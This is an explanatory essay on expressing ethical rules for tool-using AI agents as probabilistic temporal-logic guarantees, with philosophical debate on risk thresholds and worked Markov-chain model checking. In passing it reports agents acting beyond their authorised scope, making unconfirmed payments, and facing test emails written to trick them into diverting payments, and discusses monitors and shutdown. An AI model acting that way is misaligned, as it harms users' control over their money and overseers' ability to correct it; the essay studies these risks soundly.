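# Turning ethical rules for AI agents into probabilistic guarantees

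## What it means to give an ethical rule a probability

A probabilistic guarantee for an AI agent is a claim that the agent will meet a stated condition, over a stated period, with at least a stated probability. The agents discussed here are language models that use tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The ethical rules people write for them rarely take the form of such a guarantee. They tend to be short and absolute, such as "human agency is preserved" or "no one is deceived". Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, cite UNESCO's principle of "human oversight and determination" as an example, and describe turning such a principle into requirements for a particular machine as substantial work in itself.

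Language models behave differently from one run to the next, and nobody can promise that one will never break an ethical rule, so a bound on how often it does looks like a more realistic target. *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the safety of language models as the ability to bound the probability of undesirable outputs. The essay also points out that this is hard to do because people can mostly describe "undesirable" only by giving examples, and we can't calculate a bound without a definite way to tell which outputs count.

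### Why the rule is not yet true or false

Suppose an assistant leaves this record of its work. At 9:02 it reads a message from the user's landlord. At 9:03 it opens the user's bank account, at 9:04 it pays the landlord €1,150, and at 9:05 it files the receipt. This record is a trace, the sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent. We cannot yet say whether the user kept their agency in this trace, and a more detailed record would not help.

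Part of the difficulty is defining "agency". *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a test of chat assistants, defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. A capacity, unlike an event, doesn't happen at a particular time. Sturgeon and colleagues also expect any definition to conflict with some people's sense of the word, and they score six behaviours of the assistant instead of one quantity. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency, in both people and machines, as a profile across several dimensions, such as planning, learning and autonomy, each of which comes in degrees. On that view, an assistant that takes over the bills might leave its user planning less but achieving more, and a yes-or-no answer about whether the user lost agency would hide that trade-off.

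"Preserved" is also difficult to define, since it implies a comparison with an earlier or alternative condition. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for assistants that strengthen people's long-term control, therefore includes a baseline in its scheme for measuring preserved agency.

To get a truth value, someone has to replace the rule with a predicate, which is a yes-or-no test that applies to a state, an action or a record of behaviour. Grounding means tying the predicate's words to things an observer can check. A violation is an event in which the predicate is false.

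Calinescu and colleagues do this for a home-care robot. They start from the principle of human autonomy and choose the person's assent as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for autonomy. The robot detects assent through speech recognition. The resulting rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes. A program can check whether a trace follows this rule. In one candidate design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it reacted to a fall, and the checking tool returned a trace that broke the rule because more than four minutes passed between the fall and the call.

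The rule also forbade the call when a person was unconscious and so unable to assent, which is when the call is needed most. Calinescu and colleagues repair it by limiting the prohibition to people who are responsive, so the robot needs a new way of telling whether someone is. The original predicate was definite but wrong in this case, and checking traces against it would not have revealed the error.

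Using a language model to translate a rule into formal terms does not remove the risk of changing its meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the original meaning.

### An assistant for money, mail and appointments

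The running example is an assistant with access to a person's bank account, mailbox and calendar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar products called "dots", which are always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and browser, handle recurring work and follow up by text message and email. A candidate predicate for the assistant, φ from here on, is "no consequential decision is carried out without the person's informed confirmation". This predicate is an invariant because it is supposed to hold at every moment of the assistant's operation.

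Nearly every word of φ needs grounding. "Consequential" might cover any payment above €50, any message to someone outside the household, and any booking or cancellation that costs money. A decision counts as "carried out" once the bank or mail server has accepted the instruction. "Informed" could mean that the assistant displayed the amount, the recipient and whether the step can be undone. "Confirmation" could mean an affirmative reply to that display before the instruction goes out. Under these definitions, the payment at 9:04 in the landlord example is a violation, because no reply from the user precedes it. The choices are not neutral, since €50 is a negligible sum for some customers but a week's food for others.

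φ captures the person's veto, and with it much of what philosophers call sourcehood, the extent to which people are the ultimate source of their own actions. Sturgeon and colleagues cite sourcehood as a reason for an assistant to hand important decisions back to the user. Developers already train for something similar. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained that agent to ask before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

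φ still leaves out much of the user's agency. An assistant that finds forty flights, shows the user only one and gets a "yes" has fully complied. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how earlier conversations steer later ones, notes more generally that keeping the final choice does not by itself establish control over the action. *ComBodied Agents* treats explicit confirmation as only one indicator of preserved autonomy, alongside the availability of alternatives, the agent's acceptance of refusals, adjustable settings and the user's own sense of control. It also lists signs of growing dependence, such as a decline in what people attempt by themselves. Such a change takes months to appear, so the trace of a single payment cannot show it.

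φ also fails to cover omissions. If the assistant never mentions an invitation, the person loses a choice even though no decision was carried out, and an assistant that does nothing at all always satisfies φ. Temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with conditions over time, distinguishes safety properties, which have the form "nothing bad ever happens", from liveness properties, which have the form "something good eventually happens". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this distinction to agents. φ is a pure safety property. A fuller account of agency would add liveness conditions, such as requiring the assistant to eventually act on every request to change or stop its work.

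In other cases φ is too strict. A customer who has told the assistant to pay the rent every month without asking again has exercised agency, but φ counts each payment as a violation unless its author defines "confirmation" to include standing orders. For all these reasons, φ is only a proxy for agency. A probability attached to φ is about confirmations, and how well confirmations track agency must be measured separately.

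### The target form and its slots

Computer scientists write such claims in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for stating that a condition over time holds with at least, or at most, a given probability. The target form is

P≥p [G≤T φ]

The formula means that, with probability at least p, φ holds at every step up to T. G stands for "globally", and T is the horizon, the number of steps or the length of time that the guarantee covers. PCTL cannot directly express "always", as *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) points out, so the usual approach is to bound the probability of a violation. The formula then means that the probability of at least one violation by step T is at most 1 − p.

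The order of the symbols determines whether the probability applies to the whole period up to T, as it does here, or to each step separately, which is a weaker claim. If steps are independent, an agent that satisfies φ with probability 0.99 at each of ten steps has only about a 0.90 probability of satisfying it at all ten.

A probability also has to come from a model or a sample. The simplest model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving to each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state. *HyperPCTL* (2018) defines the chain as having a finite set of states, transition probabilities from each state that add up to 1, and labels that mark which basic facts are true in each state. For the assistant, the states might include "preparing a payment", "waiting for confirmation", "paid with confirmation" and "paid without confirmation", and only the last would be labelled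 a violation. A trace is a path through the chain. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitoring system for agents, learns such a chain from past traces and uses it to compute the satisfaction probability, the probability that a trace meets the stated condition. It raises an alert when the probability of staying safe falls below a set threshold.

The formula has no definite content until someone fills in six things.

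| Slot | Question | A possible entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate φ | What counts as a violation? | A consequential action with no informed confirmation before it |
| Population | Which users, in which situations? | Adult customers in their first year, hostile emails included |
| Unit | What does one trial consist of? | An episode, meaning one bounded run such as a single task |
| Horizon T | How far does the promise reach? | 100 tasks, perhaps a month of use |
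| Threshold p | How probable must compliance be? | 0.99 |
| Confidence level | How reliable is the procedure behind the bound? | 95% |

Published figures often omit some of these details. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model scores 0.99 on user confirmations for high-stakes communications. Both the task and the number closely match the running example, but the score comes without a horizon, a sample size or a confidence level. It also measures only whether the model asked, not whether the person understood the question.

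The choice of population can change a figure by more than a factor of ten. GPT-5.6 produced disallowed sexual content in about 5% of cases in a test that OpenAI built from difficult conversations, but in an estimated 0.07% of cases in a simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Neither number is wrong, because they describe different populations. A customer who reads "99.9% safe" needs to know which population the claim is about.

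The probability also depends on the horizon, or how long a run it covers. OpenAI tested dots on chains of tasks in which the agent's authority often changed from one task to the next without the user announcing it. Reviewers or automated graders flagged moderate breaches of scope in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. The satisfaction probability would have been about 0.91 for the shorter runs and about 0.80 for the longer ones.

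### What the probability ranges over

For any given trace, φ is either true or false, so the probability must come from another source. One possible source is a population of inputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about one of the safety checks in its design, which gives a binary verdict on each input but needs a probabilistic guarantee for a population of inputs. Another source is the agent's own randomness, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance and can respond differently to the same request. The probability can also express how sure an assessor is about a fact that does not vary.

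The sentence "with probability 0.99, the assistant completes a task without an unconfirmed consequential action" is compatible with each of the situations below. In all of them, 10,000 customers each give the assistant 100 tasks, and every task involves a consequential action.

| Where the 0.99 comes from | Situation | Customers who experience a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's randomness | Every task carries an independent 1% risk, for everyone | About 6,300 |
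| The variety of situations | 1% of customers use a bank website on which the assistant always misses the moment to ask | About 100, on every task |
| The assessor's uncertainty | The assessor is 99% sure that the confirmation step works for everyone; if it does not, it works for no one | None, or all 10,000 |

Every row has the same expected number of violations, 10,000 in a million tasks, but the effects on people are very different. Independent slips are spread thinly over most of the customers, who may well notice them and complain. A bank website that the assistant can't handle harms the same hundred people repeatedly, and an average over all customers almost hides this. Where the 0.99 is an assessor's degree of belief, the high figure doesn't help anyone if the remaining 1% turns out to be the truth.

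Evidence for one of these readings can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. Running the same request a thousand times measures the agent's randomness, but provides no information about customers with other banks. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*. It computes the 95% intervals for some capability scores by resampling the model's attempts at the same problems. This captures the randomness of the attempts but not all of the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too narrow, especially when the set of problems is small.

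An assessor may also be unsure what happened in a completed trace, such as whether "fine, whatever" counted as informed confirmation. Software that makes this judgment will sometimes be wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is about to send text to an outside service, and a classifier puts the probability that the text draws on secret information at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for another. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message lets the agent proceed. But the probability that at least one of the messages is sensitive is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. The paper's method carries the probabilities through to the final decision and uses the worst case, since errors on related messages are unlikely to be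 independent. Its bound still depends on sound error rates for the classifier.

Doubts about the model behind a proof are harder to express as a number. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper, argues for quantitative safety guarantees based on a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. It requires the model to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which can be stated as a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, for which no probability is available. Uncertainty about whether a bank will redesign its payment page next month is arguably Knightian. A probability of 0.99 computed from a model of today's page is conditional on the page staying the same, and the computation doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is.

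### Satisfaction probability and confidence

Guarantees based on tests usually include a confidence level as well as a probability, as in "at least 0.99, at 95% confidence". The 0.99 is a lower bound on the agent's satisfaction probability. The 95% describes the statistical procedure, and means that if testers repeated it many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the bounds they obtained would be true. Bensalem and colleagues report a compact notation for such claims, (p, δ, k), meaning that a contract holds with probability at least p, at confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps. The predicate and the population still have to be stated in words.

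OpenAI ran the agent dots 100 times with a mailbox of 500 simulated emails, 166 of them written to trick it into unauthorized actions such as diverting a payment, and recorded no successful attack. If the runs are independent, this result supports a lower bound of about 0.97, at 95% confidence, on the probability that the agent follows the rule in a given run. An agent with a true probability of 0.97 would produce 100 clean runs by luck almost 5% of the time. To claim at least 0.99 at the same confidence, OpenAI would have needed 299 clean runs.

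The threshold and the confidence level can be set separately. Raising the confidence to 99% with the threshold still at 0.99 would require 459 clean runs, and raising the threshold to 0.999 with the confidence still at 95% would require 2,995. The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting attack emails instead of runs gives 16,600 clean trials and a bound of about 0.9998 per email, but only if emails that the agent reads in the same run are independent trials, which is doubtful. OpenAI's own red-teaming model generated these attacks, and a higher confidence level would not extend the result to a different attacker.

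## Philosophical arguments about replacing a prohibition with a risk limit

The formula P≥0.99 [G≤T φ] allows a small chance that the assistant acts without the person's confirmation, whereas φ allows none. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a limit on risk can replace a prohibition. Most of the argument concerns absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. People often can't tell whether an act is of the forbidden kind, which is a problem for absolutists.

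Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to treat an act that has probability p of being the forbidden kind. An absolutist could forbid it whenever p is above 0, but almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so this rule would forbid nearly everything. An absolutist could instead forbid the act only when p is 1, but then the prohibition would almost never apply. The third option, the threshold view, sets a limit t between 0 and 1. The act is wrong whatever its benefits if p is above t, but large enough benefits can justify it if p is below t.

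An assistant that had to be certain of the user's consent could never pay a bill, because someone else might have picked up the phone and typed "yes". If even a faint chance of consent were enough, the assistant could empty the user's account. The threshold view, which requires consent to be sufficiently probable, avoids both results and looks much like a probabilistic guarantee.

The threshold view applies to each act, in light of what the agent knows at the time, whereas a probabilistic guarantee describes how often the agent fails. Suppose an assistant knowingly skips the confirmation step on one payment in every hundred. Its compliance rate per payment is 0.99, but each skipped payment is a certain violation, so the threshold view forbids it even if the assistant meets a guarantee of 0.99.

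### The two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test the threshold view with an imaginary case. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will trigger an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless that skier is shot. The shooter's moral theory requires killing culpable attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing anyone who poses a threat innocently. The shooter does not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing, and assigns each the same independent probability p of being innocent.

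Suppose the limit t is 0.01 and the probability p that each skier is innocent is 0.008. Shooting either one alone is then permissible. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², which is about 0.016. Shooting both is therefore impermissible, even though it consists only of two permissible acts. Philosophers call this the agglomeration objection.

A defender of the threshold view might answer that we should judge each shot separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that a version of the objection still applies if the shooter can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries the whole risk of 0.016, so the view forbids it, although it allows the same two killings with two bullets. An assistant paying two bills could face the same puzzle if, for each bill, there is a 0.008 chance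 that the assistant has misread the user's reply as a confirmation. A limit of 0.01 would allow two separate payments but forbid one batch payment covering both bills.

Two acts can each be permissible alone but wrong together for ordinary reasons. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can disarm by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if the technician cuts both. Cutting the second wire is permissible only if the first is intact. Huemer's version of the objection excludes such cases because it relies on a narrower principle: if one act is appropriate whether or not the agent does a second, and the second is appropriate whether or not the agent does the first, then doing both is appropriate. The threshold view violates this principle whenever two risks just below t add up to more than t.

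Huemer's main example is the criminal trial. No court can be certain of guilt, so an absolutist who wants any convictions has to accept some probability of innocence. Let t be 0.01, and suppose a court convicts only when that probability is below a thousandth of t, or one in 100,000. If it convicts a million defendants at about that level of risk, we should expect about ten to be innocent, and the probability of at least one wrongful conviction is above 0.9999. A prohibition on knowingly punishing the innocent then seems to rule out the whole system, however careful each trial is.

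### Keeping a running total

One repair is to apply the limit to the sum of an agent's risks, so that each risky act lowers the risk allowed for the next. Huemer objects that this would make the standard of proof depend on irrelevant history. If a jury with a limit of 5% has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent, it would need to be about 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure. If the sum also included the risks taken by all other juries, the standard would approach certainty as the number of trials grew.

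The objection is persuasive for juries because the defendants are different people, and one defendant's treatment shouldn't depend on what happened to another. It is weaker for an assistant that serves one customer, because the risks of unconfirmed payments fall mainly on that customer, who has good reason to care about the total. If the assistant took several risks with the customer's account in the first week of the month, it seems reasonable for it to ask for confirmation more often in the second. Engineers already build planners that share a risk limit among the steps of a plan.

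The objection applies again if the developer keeps a single risk allowance for all customers. A customer who signs up in December would then get a more hesitant assistant than one who signed up in January, only because other people had used up the allowance.

### Limits for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to the skier case in 2008 by arguing that a constraint against killing the innocent exists because of what each individual can object to. The first skier can object to a high risk of being killed while innocent, but no one can object to the combined risk of 0.016, because no one bears it. On their view, the limit therefore applies to each person separately, and the shooter may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two. This view also allows a criminal justice system, since each person's risk of wrongful punishment can be small even when some wrongful punishments are nearly inevitable.

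The first problem with this reply is that several risks can fall on the same person, and then the agglomeration objection applies as before. Huemer grants that the failure may be less troubling here because such cases are rarer, but they are normal for a personal assistant, which acts for the same customer many times a week. Two payments that each carry a risk of 0.008 expose that customer to a combined risk of about 0.016. A per-person limit is therefore useful only if it covers everything the assistant does for the person over a stated period.

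The other problem is that a per-person limit doesn't depend on how many people are at risk. Huemer supposes the limit is 10% and imagines a soldier fighting a just war who can end it in any of several ways. Shooting the enemy leader's brother carries a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent person. Bombing a certain building carries a 10% risk of killing 500 innocent people. In a third tactic, a computer picks one of ten cities at random and the soldier destroys it. This certainly kills a million innocent people, but each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. The per-person limit forbids the first tactic and allows the other two.

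Software can produce the same pattern without malice. In the earlier example of 10,000 customers, the same 0.99 can come from independent errors spread over many people or from one possible fault that affects everyone or no one. If each customer's risk is the same in both situations, a limit on each person's risk permits both or rules out both.

### Where the number could come from

Critics of the threshold view also complain that any particular limit, such as 0.1% rather than 0.2%, is arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. (Deontologists believe in constraints that good consequences alone do not override.) One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1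 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2, even though it does worse if the coin lands heads. It is hard to see a reason to prefer the first.

Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If there was no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above every ordinary value, and breaking one ranks below them all. Let q be the probability that there was a promise. Painting is worth at least 20 only if there was a promise, which has probability q, while the game is worth that much only if there wasn't, which has probability 1 − q. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each of the other possible values, so it dominates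 exactly when q is at least 1 − q, meaning at least 0.5.

This threshold is very lax, though not arbitrary. Under it, an assistant would be wrong to make a payment only if there was at least a 50% chance that the user had not confirmed it. The threshold is also the same for a white lie and a killing. Tarsney treats it as a minimum standard that other principles could make stricter. He also reports that the threshold falls, possibly almost to zero, when the agent is very uncertain about the background value of its options, and that it can then depend on how serious the violation would be. None of this supports 0.01 specifically, so someone who proposes that figure for an assistant has to defend it on other grounds.

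Tarsney answers the agglomeration problem by judging each choice separately. Whether a combination of choices is permissible, if that can be judged at all, follows from whether each choice in it is permissible. This fits how constraints usually work, since most deontologists would forbid a person to lie now even if that kept the same person from telling five lies later. Tarsney counts firing the single bullet as two choices, because the shooter could also have shot each skier separately. But if the only available shot would hit both skiers, the shot counts as one choice, and it exceeds the limit. Tarsney admits that it is extremely counterintuitive for permission to depend on whether the shooter had another way to shoot.

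A further thought experiment shows why this distinction matters. An agent has a thousand buttons. Pressing any one of them saves ten people but carries an independent 0.01 risk of killing a different innocent person. Pressing all of them makes at least one death almost certain (a probability of about 0.99996). If each press is permissible, it is hard to explain why pressing all the buttons at once, or pressing a master button with the same effect, is not. The next step removes the individual buttons and leaves only the master button. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should object at this step, because the remaining steps lead to killing ten named people to save 10,000.

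A company that releases one model to all its customers is arguably in the position of the agent who has only the master button. It does not decide on each payment separately, and releasing the model makes some unconfirmed payments nearly certain. Tarsney's defence of judging choices one at a time might therefore apply to the assistant's individual decisions but not to the company's decision to release it.

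### Ranking duties above benefits

Absolutism is an example of lexical priority, a ranking in which one kind of consideration always beats another. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) responds to the objection that such rankings lead to unacceptable decisions under risk. If we measure duties and benefits on a single open-ended scale, enough small benefits will outweigh any violation, which is too permissive. But the slightest risk of a violation outweighs every benefit if we give duties a separate scale that always comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lee-Stronach keeps the separate scale but ignores very small probabilities. The ignored risks can still add up, which is the agglomeration problem again.

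Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that an absolutist theory cannot meet four conditions at once if it judges an act by its own risk alone, without comparing it to the alternatives. The conditions are that the theory gives a verdict in every case, allows some risks, forbids others that fall short of certainty, and treats morally equivalent acts alike. The proof relies on the fact that acts with small, permissible risks can add up to a sequence with the same risk profile as a forbidden act.

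Such a theory also fails when every option exceeds the limit. An assistant might be able to stop a suspected fraud only by acting without confirmation, using either a method with a 0.02 risk of overriding the user's wishes or one with a 0.5 risk. A fixed limit of 0.01 prohibits both and gives no reason to prefer the first.

Other versions avoid this problem, including one that caps the total value of benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives is never worth more than 100 in total, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong, but a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable if the benefits are near the cap. In general, the highest acceptable risk is the cap divided by the loss from a violation.

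To get a limit of 0.01 with the same ceiling, we would have to set the penalty for a violation at 10,000 points, a hundred times the greatest benefit the assistant could provide. Even then, a risk of 0.01 would be acceptable only for benefits close to the maximum. A convenience worth 1 point would justify a risk of no more than 0.0001, so a single limit for all tasks allows too much risk for trivial ones.

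The ceiling also matters when risks combine. An act with a 0.008 risk has an expected harm of 80, so benefits close to 100 can justify it. Two such acts have an expected harm of 160, but their joint benefits still cannot exceed 100, so once the agent has done the first, the second is wrong. The theory avoids contradiction because whether each act is permissible now depends on the other, but in practice this amounts to keeping a running total.

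Lee-Stronach justifies the ceiling by arguing that the moral value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. Critics can still ask why a benefit to one person should count for less because other people benefit too.

### Whose risk an artificial agent takes

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that deontologists need a systematic theory of choice under uncertainty, partly because engineers are already building artificial agents based on probability theory and decision theory. Lazar warns that without such a theory, future AI agents will all be consequentialists, judging acts only by the value of their outcomes. Artificial agents could also apply rules that are too demanding for people, since these agents can process more information than people can and do not panic.

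In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk for an AI agent depends on whom it acts for. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for its user, who faces one choice at a time, or for a designer or regulator, who in effect settles thousands of similar choices at once.

One of Thoma's examples is a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 compared with 0.003. Thoma thinks many people would still stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who decides 100,000 independent cases should expect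 about 300 deaths from staying in the lane and about 200 from changing lanes. The chance that changing lanes leads to more than 250 deaths is only about 0.7%. Thoma argues that the cautious policy of staying in the lane looks unreasonable from the designer's perspective.

The example is about attitudes to risk, not prohibitions, but the change of perspective matters for both. A customer considering one payment sees a 0.008 chance of a mistake, while a developer considering a million such payments can expect about 8,000 mistakes and cannot plausibly call them unlikely.

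Philosophers disagree about whether the developer's perspective should prevail. Lazar denies that good long-run results justify an individual decision, because constraints exist to stop people from reasoning that way. Thoma could reply that the developer does make the large decision, so its total effects result directly from one choice. This reply seems right about the developer's responsibility, but it doesn't follow that an individual customer has to accept a bad trade just because other customers gain from it.

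### The case for keeping prohibitions absolute

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for training AI systems with constraints that no amount of expected value can override. If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have correctly worked out what its developers would want. A flat prohibition is therefore a good safeguard even for someone who rejects absolutism as a moral theory and thinks that killing could in principle be justified. Barrington adds that constraints would keep a system from replacing humanity with beings that convert resources into happiness more efficiently, and from trying catastrophic actions in order to learn from them. A duty not to interfere with a shutdown button would also make the system easier to correct.

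The argument about mistaken goals is strongest for acts that developers would almost never want, such as emptying a customer's account. A customer may want the assistant to pay a bill without asking, so proposing to do so is not much evidence that the assistant has the wrong goals. The case for a flat prohibition therefore supports an absolute ban on emptying the account more clearly than it supports φ as a whole.

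Even Barrington's constraints contain a risk limit. Every act has some chance of violating a duty, so Barrington's agent calculates the expected weight of the violation and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number. If a killing has a weight of 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.02, any chance below 0.01 of killing one person rounds to zero, and the agent decides by ordinary costs and benefits. The method accounts for severity, since a risk of killing a billion people would have to be a billion times smaller to round to zero. But two acts that each carry a 0.008 risk of killing one person round to zero when assessed separately and to 0.02 when assessed together. Barrington suggests finer rounding for an agent that has already taken some risk, which again requires keeping a running total.

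Barrington also describes how a prohibition might work inside a machine. One component looks for the most rewarding action, and a second vetoes any action whose risk of violating a duty is too high. In the assistant, the second component could be a program that holds every payment until it has found a matching reply from the user. The instruction to the assistant would remain "never", and a figure such as 0.99 would describe how reliably the system enforces it. Because the probability is only a claim about the system and not part of the assistant's rule, the assistant can't treat the remaining 0.01 as permission to break the rule when that would be useful.

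### The unit of the limit and who may set it

The objections to the threshold view apply most strongly to limits on single acts, because anyone can meet such a limit by dividing a large risk into small pieces. For the assistant, a better limit would cover the total risk from all tasks done for one customer over a whole period. The customer bears most of that risk and can reasonably object if it grows too large.

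Huemer's war example shows that the developer also needs a limit for all customers together. A limit on the expected number of people affected, along with a separate limit on the chance that very many are affected at once, would be more informative than a limit on the probability of at least one violation. The latter would be useless because, with enough customers, that probability approaches 1 for any realistic assistant.

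Thoma sees reasons to let users adjust the settings, because reasonable people disagree about risk, and reasons to let designers decide, because only designers and regulators can control the total effect. Thoma argues that a design has to adopt either the user's perspective or the designer's, because the two can recommend opposite actions, as they do for the car. The two are easier to combine when setting limits on unconfirmed payments. The developer can set a maximum risk for everyone, and a cautious customer can ask for a stricter limit in exchange for answering more questions.

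If a customer expresses no preference, someone has to choose a default. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a disagreement about this kind of choice. Buchak argued in 2017 that we should use a person's own attitude to risk, when we know it, to evaluate the effects on that person. Bovens argued in 2015 that someone deciding for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be.

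A customer's consent also doesn't cover everyone the assistant affects. An unconfirmed email can embarrass a colleague, and a cancelled booking can cost a small business an evening's income. Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. By that standard, a developer and a customer cannot set the risk limit by themselves when the risk falls on people who get nothing from the assistant.

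## Proofs from a model: probabilistic temporal logic

A developer can also defend a figure such as 0.99 by calculating it. An engineer models how the assistant and its surroundings behave, then states the condition in PCTL, a probabilistic temporal logic that Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994 to reason about time and reliability together. A program called a model checker then works out whether the model satisfies the condition. The calculation involves no sampling, so the result needs no confidence level, but it holds only for the model.

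### The operators of PCTL

PCTL has formulas about traces and formulas about states. The formulas about traces use four operators.

| Operator | Symbol | True of a trace if | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | X a | a holds at the next step | The user's reply arrives at the next step |
| Until | a U b | b holds at some step, and a holds at every step before it | The money stays in the account until the user confirms |
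| Eventually | F a | a holds at some step | The assistant stops |
| Always | G a | a holds at every step | No unconfirmed decision occurs |

A bound on the last three operators limits the number of steps they cover, so F≤3 a means that a holds at some point within three steps. "Until" requires b to happen, so the example in the table is false if the user never answers, even if no money has moved.

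The probability operator turns a formula about traces into one about a state. P≥p [ψ] is true in a state if the traces that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p. On a Markov chain, the probability of a stretch of trace is the product of its transition probabilities, and the total is the sum of these products over all the stretches that satisfy ψ.

Because the result is again a formula about a state, formulas can be nested. For example:

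P≥0.99 [G≤100 (stop requested → P≥0.95 [F≤3 stopped])]

This means that, with probability at least 0.99, in every state the assistant enters over 100 steps in which the user has asked it to stop, its chance of stopping within three steps is at least 0.95. A developer could use such a formula to add the kind of liveness condition that φ lacks.

### A chain worked by hand

Suppose the assistant is always in one of three states: normal service, decision pending, or violation. From normal service, a consequential decision becomes pending at the next step with probability 0.1; otherwise normal service continues. When a decision is pending, the person confirms it with probability 0.99 and the assistant returns to normal service; otherwise a violation follows. The violation state is absorbing, meaning the chain never leaves it, so a trace counts as a failure from its first violation onward.

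Let n(k) be the probability of no violation in the next k steps from normal service, and d(k) the same probability when a decision is pending. With no steps left nothing can go wrong, so n(0) and d(0) are both 1. For every larger k:

n(k) = 0.9 × n(k−1) + 0.1 × d(k−1)

d(k) = 0.99 × n(k−1)

The second equation has no term for the remaining 0.01 because the probability of avoiding a violation that has already happened is 0. The method is called backward iteration because it starts at the end of the horizon, where the answer is obvious, and works back one step at a time.

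| Steps left | From normal service | With a decision pending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99000 |
| 2 | 0.99900 | 0.99000 |
| 3 | 0.99810 | 0.98901 |
| 4 | 0.99719 | 0.98812 |
| 11 | 0.99086 | 0.98184 |
| 12 | 0.98996 | 0.98095 |
| 100 | 0.91375 | 0.90544 |
| 1,000 | 0.40275 | 0.39909 |

The two-step figure is easy to check. The only way to reach a violation in two steps is for a decision to become pending and the person not to confirm it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

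In normal service, the assistant satisfies P≥0.99 [G≤T φ] for horizons of up to 11 steps and narrowly fails at 12. If a decision is already pending, it satisfies the formula for only two steps. In the long run, about one step in eleven has a decision pending, and each pending decision carries a 1% risk of violation, so the probability of having no violations falls by about 0.09% per step. With no time limit, the probability of never having a violation is 0.

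### When the agent chooses

A Markov decision process adds choice to a Markov chain. Each state has several actions, each with its own transition probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing an action. Once we fix a policy, the process becomes a Markov chain, so the calculation above applies.

Suppose the assistant can ask for confirmation in two ways when a decision is pending. A full display of the amount and recipient leads to a violation 1% of the time, while a terse question leads to one 5% of the time because people misread it more often. The process now has a range of satisfaction probabilities. A model checker finds the ends of the range by taking the best or the worst action at each round of the backward iteration. Over 11 steps from normal service, the satisfaction probability is 0.991 at best and 0.955 at worst.

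In a Markov decision process, P≥0.99 [G≤11 φ] is true only if every policy meets the limit, and the worst one makes it false here. This standard is too strict if the developer knows that the assistant always uses the full display, but it is right for whatever the developer can't predict, such as an attacker's next email or the effect of a software update.

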